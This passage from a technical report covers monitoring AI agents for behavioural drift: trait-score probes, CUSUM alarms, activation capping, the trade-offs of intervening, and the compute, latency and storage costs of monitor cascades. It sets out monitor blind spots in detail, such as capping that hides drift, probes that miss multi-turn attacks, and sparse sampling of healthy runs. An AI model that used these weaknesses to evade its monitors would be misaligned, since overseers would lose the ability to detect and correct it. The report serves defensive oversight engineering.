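| Pause the agent | Delay | Prevents further actions |
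| Correct automatically | May spoil a healthy run | Acts at once, if the correction works |

At 20 minutes per alarm, reviewing all 107 alarms in the example takes about 36 hours, of which less than two and a half are spent on real drift. If a second check confirms 90% of real alarms and dismisses 95% of false ones, about 6 real and 5 false alarms remain, and reviewing them takes less than four hours. Apart from its price, the main requirement for the second check is that it uses different evidence from the alarm. If a change of subject moved the trait score, another probe on the same activations may make the same mistake.

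A second model could read the agent's recent actions instead. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) warns that a language model's verdict can vary between attempts, and that a model which both judges and advises may base its advice on a biased judgement. In the paper's design, a separate monitor checks each step after the agent has reasoned about an action but before the action runs, and calls an adviser only when it finds drift.

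Asking the agent about itself is a weaker check. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) prompted models to adopt particular personalities and found that the models' self-descriptions changed as intended, but their behaviour in tasks mostly did not. An agent's answers could therefore confirm a change that has no effect on its work.

The reviewer should look back over earlier steps as well as the latest one. The mean delay is 80 steps, so the agent may have taken dozens of actions since the drift began. The step after the CUSUM last returned to zero is a reasonable place to start. Safeguards that don't depend on the alarm also matter, because the alarm in the example misses three of the ten drifting runs. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) reports that 14 of 35 developers of agent products checked whether actions had been completed correctly, and nine restricted the agent's access to data and tools.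 Some developers added human checks partway through longer tasks.

Restoring the agent's instructions is easy, and Ding and colleagues' short anchor reversed most of the measured change in manner. Its effect on practical tasks was less lasting. In a test of strict output formats on Claude Sonnet 5, the anchor raised the share of correct answers by 12.9 percentage points immediately afterwards, but by only 3.3 points after about 100 further messages. An exchange of the same form that didn't mention character worked about as well. Wang automates a similar response by classifying each turn as aligned, neutral or deviating and adding the result to the agent's context. An operator who did this with trait scores that are prone to false alarms would often tell a healthy agent that it is drifting.

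After a pause, the operator can let the agent continue, restore its instructions or restart it with an empty context. A restart removes the history that may have caused the drift, but also what the agent has learned about the task. Ding and colleagues compared the next tool call after the real session with the next call after an equally long extract from an unrelated session. All three models they tested chose more accurate arguments after the real session, which they attribute to knowledge of the task. When they counted missing and unreadable calls as failures, the difference remained statistically significant for only one model.

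### Activation capping

Activation capping corrects the model during generation. Lu and colleagues change an activation h whenever its projection onto the Assistant Axis falls below a level τ:

h ← h − v · min(v · h − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to unit length. If τ is 1.2 and a token's projection is 0.9, the minimum is −0.3, so the formula adds 0.3v to the activation, which raises the projection to 1.2. If the projection is 1.4, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every token's activation.

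To choose τ, Lu and colleagues measured projections on 912,000 answers, some from the default Assistant and most from the model in other roles. They compared the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as values of τ, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. Capping had a useful effect only when applied to several layers at once, so they capped 8 of 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

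With the best settings, the rate of harmful answers fell by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that used a persona to elicit such answers. The models did no worse on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose the settings using the same kinds of test, so the results may be somewhat optimistic. None of the tests involved a long agent run.

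The capping level is too high to use as an alarm threshold. It is the 25th percentile of scores from answers given mostly in other roles, which is close to the mean for the normal Assistant, so about half of healthy readings fall below it. If step scores are independent, an alarm at that level would fire within ten steps in 99.9% of healthy runs. The level works for capping because a reading slightly below it leads to only a slight correction, whereas every alarm needs a response.

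Capping also hides drift from a monitor that reads the corrected score at a capped layer, because that score can never fall below τ. The monitor should read the score before the correction, or use an earlier layer, which capping can affect only through the text that the model writes. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) capped Qwen 3 32B only while it generated answers, in one conversation that had previously led it away from the Assistant. Its answers stayed near the Assistant end, but scores on the user's words hardly changed. This is another reason for a drift monitor to leave out text that the model didn't write.

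A corrected score doesn't guarantee corrected behaviour. In Ding and colleagues' steering experiment with Qwen, the judge's grade fell by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 3 as the score recovered. They steered at only one layer, whereas Lu and colleagues capped eight, so the experiment doesn't show that capping would fail too.

Correcting several traits at once adds another risk, because the corrections can weaken each other. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* steered Qwen3-8B along two directions at once, for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. With some pairs, the model expressed each trait much less than when steered along that trait's direction alone. This never happened when the model already showed one of the two traits strongly without steering. Steering raised nine traits useful in agents, such as resourcefulness and ethical conduct, by only 2.4 to 3.8 points out of 100 on average.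 These traits were already strong, so the result doesn't show whether steering could restore them after drift.

### When a correct alarm leads to a harmful intervention

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a program acts on accurate warnings. They trained a small language model to predict from an agent's steps whether it would fail its task. On new tasks, this model reached an AUROC of 0.94. When it estimated the probability of failure at above 60%, the program either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning to the agent's context. Agents had up to 15 actions per task, and the program could intervene up to three times.

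The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without intervention and with undoing, using the critic's unadjusted probabilities. HotpotQA contains questions that require several facts, GAIA contains research tasks done with tools, and ALFWorld contains simulated household tasks.

| Agent | HotpotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 → 53.3 | 18.9 → 14.5 | 5.8 → 7.9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 → 70.3 | 34.4 → 23.3 | 14.7 → 15.8 |
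| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 → 38.0 | 46.7 → 13.3 | 16.1 → 16.6 |

An intervention can rescue a task that would have failed or spoil one that would have succeeded. If p is the failure rate without intervention, r the share of failures rescued and d the share of successes spoiled, then

change in success rate = pr − (1 − p)d

The change is positive only if p exceeds d/(r + d). In a pilot with 50 ALFWorld tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervention could help only if the agent failed on more than 82% of tasks. The agent failed on 89% of them, for which the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points. Undoing actions gained 4.7 points. On all 202 tasks, the largest gain was 2.8 points, from adding warnings.

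Better prediction would not have helped much. On HotpotQA, Qwen completed 57% of tasks when left alone, 51% when the critic chose when to intervene, and 49% when the program intervened equally often at random. Intervening only in tasks that would otherwise fail would have gained 4 to 8 points across the three agents, while running each task twice and always choosing the better result would have gained 7 to 11 points. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, which often made an agent abandon a correct answer.

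A drift alarm that needs dozens of steps would rarely interrupt so early. The critic also predicted failure at short tasks by reading text, so its rescue and disruption rates don't carry over to drift. The formula still applies to the runs in which the alarm fires. With 7 real alarms and 100 false ones, a correction rescues more runs than it spoils only if 7r exceeds 100d, where r is the share of drifting runs it rescues and d is the share of healthy runs it spoils. If it rescues half of the drifting runs, it must spoil fewer than 3.5% of the healthy ones. If a drifting run does 20 times as much damage as a spoiled one, that limit rises to 70%.

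Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before turning on automatic intervention. In a pilot of that size, the operator can trigger the correction at random points in healthy runs to measure how often it spoils them. But if only one run in 1,000 drifts, a hundred runs would probably contain no drift, so the operator would have to induce it, for instance with prompts or steering, to test whether the correction reverses it. A correction that reverses induced drift may not work on drift that develops by itself.

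## What does continuous monitoring cost in compute and latency?

Computing trait scores takes almost no compute compared with running the model. The larger burdens are the time people spend on alarms and the overhead of extracting activations from the inference software, which depends heavily on how the operator extracts them.

The table compares five costs on one scale for the earlier example of 10,000 runs with 107 alarms. It assumes 5,000 steps per run, 500 tokens per step, ten traits and a model with 70 billion parameters. The prices are illustrative: $2 per million tokens that a model reads or writes, $60 an hour for a reviewer, and $20 a month per terabyte of storage.

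| Cost | Amount | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Dot products | As much arithmetic as generating 29,000 tokens | $0.06 |
| Getting activations out | 0.2% to 5% of computing capacity | $100 to $2,500 |
| Storage of every token score | 1 TB | $20 a month |
| Second check, reading 100 steps per alarm | 5.4 million tokens | $11 |
| Human review of every alarm | 36 hours | $2,140 |

Generating the agents' text would cost $50,000 at these prices. If the second check filters out most false alarms, as in the earlier example, human review drops to less than four hours, which costs about $220.

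### The dot product

In a 70-billion-parameter model of width 8,192, computing one trait score takes 8,192 multiplications and 8,191 additions, or about 16,000 operations. A forward pass, the computation the model performs for each token, takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 140 billion. One score therefore adds about one part in 8.5 million to the compute per token. Scoring all 1,036 of Scherbakov and colleagues' directions would add 0.012%.

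In practice, a score takes longer to compute than these counts suggest. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) applied a linear probe to activations from every layer at the last token of the prompt. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has a width of 8,192, the probe used 663,552 activation values and added 0.69 milliseconds. In Qwen3-1.7B, it used 59,392 values and added 0.38 milliseconds. The larger probe used eleven times as many values but took less than twice as long, so most of the time probably went into starting the operations and moving data.

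A delay of 0.69 milliseconds is negligible once per prompt, but a drift monitor scores every generated token. The paper gives a typical generation time of 5 to 50 milliseconds per token, so the same delay after every token would add between 1.4% and 14% to generation time. A drift monitor therefore needs a more efficient connection to the model.

### Getting activations out of the serving engine

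Serving engines, the software that runs a model for many requests at once, get much of their speed from techniques that make activations harder to read.

Activations start out in the memory of the accelerator, usually a GPU, and the link to the host computer limits how fast they can be copied out. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes DMI-Lib, a tool that stores activations in a buffer on the GPU and moves them to the host in the background. If activations arrive faster than the link can carry them, the buffer fills up, and the engine must wait or discard some. In a test that only processed prompts, capturing data at 325 points in the model increased the running time by 575% to 726%.

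A drift monitor can avoid most of this traffic by computing the dot products on the GPU and copying only the scores. At two bytes per number, one activation takes 16,384 bytes, while ten 4-byte scores take 40. Losing some scores at random does little harm. If 10% of step scores go missing, the mean delay in detecting a shift of 0.5 rises from 80 steps to about 89. But the losses may not be random if the engine is busiest during particular kinds of work.

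Many inference engines record a sequence of GPU operations once, as a compiled execution graph, and then replay it without running the model's Python code. Researchers usually read activations with a PyTorch hook, a Python function that runs when a layer finishes. The hook doesn't run during a replay, so using one can force the engine back to a slower mode.

*Language Model Security Modules* (2026) solves this by putting the copying operation inside the recorded sequence. The operation also writes the engine's current step number, which a later check compares with the expected one. If the numbers differ, the capture has failed, and the engine refuses the affected requests. A drift alarm could respond more mildly by marking a gap in the series.

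**Models split across devices.** A large model often runs on several GPUs. If each GPU holds different layers, only the one with the monitored layer needs to compute scores. If each GPU holds part of the activation vector, the dot product splits into the same parts:

v · h = v₁ · h₁ + v₂ · h₂ + v₃ · h₃ + v₄ · h₄

With four GPUs and a width of 8,192, each GPU multiplies 2,048 pairs of numbers for each trait and sends one partial sum. DMI-Lib instead records each GPU's part separately, and other software joins them later. On Qwen3-14B split across GPUs, DMI-Lib increased the running time by 1.7% to 3.3%.

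In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model computes activations for every proposed token, including those it rejects, so the monitor has to wait for the check and drop the scores of rejected tokens. Otherwise the step average would include text that the agent never wrote.

An agent's software typically sends the whole history back to the model at each step. To avoid reprocessing it, the inference engine caches the intermediate results that later tokens need, but the cache usually doesn't include the activations a monitor reads. *Language Model Security Modules* therefore reads activations only at the last token of the prompt, which the engine always computes.

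A drift monitor can score each token as the agent writes it, so caching causes little trouble during normal operation. But if the monitor loses its scores, or the operator wants to try a new direction on old text, the model must process that text again. If the cache expires and the engine reprocesses the history, the monitor must also avoid counting the same tokens twice.

### Support in current engines

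The open-source engine vLLM has been able to save activations since version 0.18. The feature is mainly meant to supply training data for draft models (Schmitt-Ulms, *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*). The engine passes activations to a dummy draft model, which stores them, and a separate component writes them to disk.

This design doesn't suit a drift alarm, because it saves activations only for the prompt. An operator could send each finished step back as a prompt, but the model would process every token twice. The second pass would take 140 billion operations per token, compared with 16,000 to compute a score. The dummy draft model also takes the place of a real one, so the operator presumably can't use speculative decoding at the same time.

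The first version of vLLM's hidden state extraction feature made the engine wait while it wrote files. The feature's documentation, *Hidden State Extraction*, describes writing files in the background, with eight threads by default. It also instructs users to turn off chunked prefill, which processes a long prompt in pieces so that other requests don't have to wait. Schmitt-Ulms had listed chunked prefill as supported by the design. Turning it off could cause significant delays when agents have long histories.

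In ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*, vLLM processed 14,833 prompt tokens per second with its own hidden state extraction and 23,995 with DMI, in batches of 32 requests. ProjectDMX develops DMI, so this is not an independent comparison.

Plug-ins are more promising. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in that builds its capture operation into the engine's recorded sequence by default. Yu and colleagues had found a vLLM Hook plug-in unusable even at one request per second, when the first token took 152 to 252 milliseconds instead of 12 to 34. They attribute the delay to copying that blocks the engine and prevents it from replaying the recorded sequence, so their result probably applies to the earlier version.

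### Measured overhead

The cost depends mainly on how much the monitor reads and how it is connected. Gao captured one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) measured a safety probe on Ling-3.0-flash with 1 to 32 simultaneous requests. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) ran 1,000 probes at once on Gemma-2-9B, reading every token at all 42 layers. Yu and colleagues tested three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on one H100 GPU.

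| Source | What the monitor did | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gao | Captured one layer without scoring it | Too small to measure at batch size 1, 0.067% at batch size 8 |
| *SingProbe Technical Report* | Scored tokens during generation | 0.18% to 0.45% more time per token |
| Spanioli and David | Ran 1,000 linear probes | 4% to 5% lower throughput |
| Spanioli and David | Ran 1,000 larger probes (small neural networks or sparse autoencoders) | 19% to 34% lower throughput |
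| Yu and colleagues | Copied one activation per layer to the host with DMI-Lib | 1.0% to 3.3% overhead |
| Yu and colleagues | Captured seven points per layer with DMI-Lib | 0.4% to 6.8% overhead |
| Yu and colleagues | Captured seven points per layer with PyTorch hooks | 34% to 60% overhead |

A drift monitor with ten traits and one layer needs much less computation than 1,000 probes on 42 layers, so a well-built one should have overhead closer to that in the first two rows. This is an inference, since none of these tests tracked trait scores through a long agent run. Gao's figure also excludes the probe itself. His forward pass took about 26 milliseconds at batch size 1, and the captured activations occupied 4 to 41 MiB of memory.

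Monitoring can delay some users even when average throughput barely changes. With 1,000 of Spanioli and David's own probes, which apply simple logical rules to a few features, average throughput fell by only 2% to 3%. But at eight requests per second, 99th-percentile token latency rose by 5.5% with these probes, 23.7% with small neural networks, and 95.5% with sparse autoencoders. Larger probes also left less GPU memory for the engine's cache of earlier text, reducing its capacity to between 68% and 72%.

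### Storage

At two bytes per number, the activations of 10 million tokens from one layer of the 70-billion-parameter model take

10,000,000 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 164 GB

Ten 4-byte scores per token take 400 MB for ten million tokens, the output of only four runs in the example. Storing data from the 299 healthy runs needed to certify a 1% false-alarm rate would take about 12 TB for activations and about 30 GB for scores.

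An operator who keeps only scores can't test a new trait direction on old runs. Storing the mean activation of each step mostly solves this. Because projection is linear, the stored mean gives that step's mean score on any direction from the same layer, apart from rounding. A 5,000-step run then takes 82 MB, and 299 runs take about 24 GB. The operator loses the scores of individual tokens and can't later change which tokens count toward the mean unless the monitor stores separate means for code, prose and reasoning. The stored means also become outdated when the model changes.

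In a test by Yu and colleagues with Qwen3-4B, saving activations to a database also increased total running time, by 4.9% when the database was on disk and 1.3% when it was in memory.

### Waiting for the score or scoring afterwards

The agent can wait for the monitor's result before each action, or it can continue while the monitor scores the step. Waiting adds little latency if the engine computes the scores during generation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a probe can produce its output while the model is choosing tokens, whereas a separate classifier of the model's output lags by at least one forward pass.

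Wang's text-based drift detector is slower, taking 1.8 seconds per user prompt on an ordinary processor. If an agent waited that long at each of 5,000 steps, the run would take two and a half hours longer.

Drift rarely justifies such a wait. The CUSUM used earlier needs 80 steps on average to detect a shift of 0.5, and after that many steps, blocking the next action prevents only a small part of the possible harm. If the program collects scores and runs the test only once every ten steps, the alarm comes four or five steps later on average and never more than nine.

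Blocking makes more sense for individual actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database or sending a payment. Those need a check of the action itself, because the agent's trait score can be normal when it makes a serious mistake. The operator can also make the agent wait only when the evidence of drift is fairly strong, for example when the CUSUM is above half its threshold. If the scores in a healthy run are independent, this delays about 20 of 5,000 steps.

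### Cascades

In a cascade, a cheap monitor covers all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a more expensive one. Cunningham and colleagues give its cost as

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where f is the share of harmless cases that the first stage passes on. They ignore harmful cases because these are rare.

The formula explains most of the compute savings in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. In an earlier design, Cunningham and colleagues screened all traffic with a language model that used about a third as much compute as the second-stage classifier, and passed on about 10%. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per conversation, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. They then replaced the first model with a linear probe, which uses almost no compute and passed on about 5.5% of traffic, so the total is about 0.055 units. This is roughly an eightfold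 reduction, the same ratio they report.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the full system adds about 1% to compute, compared with 23.7% for the first generation of these classifiers. The 1% figure is for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The same classifiers would add a larger percentage to a model that uses less compute.

In a month-long trial on production traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. That rate is low for a chat service, but if each step of an agent run had the same independent chance of a false alarm, 92% of healthy 5,000-step runs would have at least one.

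Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. The probe decides cases above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and a Gemini model decides those in between. The probe alone costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as a Gemini monitor. One cascade had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Passing 8% of cases to the larger model also gave a lower error than either monitor alone. The error ranges overlap, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

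Unlike these misuse screens, a drift cascade could let the operator call the second check before the sum reaches the full threshold of 20.9, because CUSUM builds up gradually. Calling it at half the threshold cuts the mean delay for a shift of 0.5 from 80 steps to about 38. In healthy runs, the sum reaches half the threshold about once every 2,600 steps, or nearly twice per run.

Across 10,000 runs, that comes to about 19,000 checks. If each one reads 100 steps, the second model reads about 960 million tokens, or 4% of what the agents generate, and costs about $1,900. Human review is the greater problem. If the second check wrongly confirms 5% of these cases, people must spend about 320 hours reviewing nearly 1,000 false alarms. An early check is therefore practical only if it is extremely accurate or leads to a milder response, such as asking for approval of risky actions until the sum falls.

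### Activation scores compared with reading the transcript

The main alternative to a trait score is a language model that reads what the agent wrote and did. Kramár and colleagues estimate that monitoring every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost. A smaller model costs less, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen inputs to Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25%. At that rate, monitoring all 10,000 runs in the example would cost $12,500.

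These figures assume the reader processes each token once. If it reread the run from the beginning at every step, it would process about 2,500 times as much text over 5,000 steps. Caching avoids this rereading, and Cunningham and colleagues rely on it to run their classifier on a response as the model writes it.

A separate monitoring model also needs its own memory. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), systems with a separate safety model peaked at 8.0 to 22.8 GB of GPU memory, while systems with probes on the model already running peaked at 6.5 to 7.0 GB. Even the most elaborate probe was more than twice as fast as the smallest separate model.

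The reader's great advantage is that it also works on closed models, since it doesn't need access to the weights. Wang's detector works on closed models too, and it uses much less compute because it only compares embeddings. It reached an AUC of 0.83 on prompts from real coding sessions, but it can't detect a change that appears only in what the agent writes.

A reader can also explain its verdict by quoting the passages that led to it. Trait scores only show which steps were unusually high or low, and a person still has to find out why. Spanioli and David's logical rules, such as one that classifies a message as spam when certain features are active, are easier to interpret than an ordinary probe. Across 24 text-classification tasks, their best type of compact rule averaged 80.5% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the best probe on raw activations. The rules are also only as clear as the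 machine-written descriptions of the features, some of which are vague or wrong.

In Kramár and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash and their selected probe each missed 8.6% of short attacks. Flash missed fewer of the attacks that developed over several turns (13.5%, compared with 26.3% for the probe) but more of those that used known tricks for evading safeguards (8.7%, compared with 2.4%). The attacks over several turns are closer to drift, but the probe used only its highest ten-token average and didn't accumulate evidence, so we can infer little from these results about how a CUSUM on trait scores would perform.

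Combining a probe with a separate classifier can help. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted attacks, a probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores correlated with each other. Their production system uses a weighted average of the two scores, with 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. For drift, a reader could notice an unauthorised action that leaves the trait score normal, and the score could reveal a slight change of manner that isn't obvious in any single passage.

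A cascade loses part of this benefit, because runs with healthy trait scores never reach the reader. Sending the reader a random sample of those runs would help only a little. In the example, ten of the 10,000 runs drift. Reading a random 1% of all runs in full would cost up to $500 and have about a 10% chance of including any of the ten.
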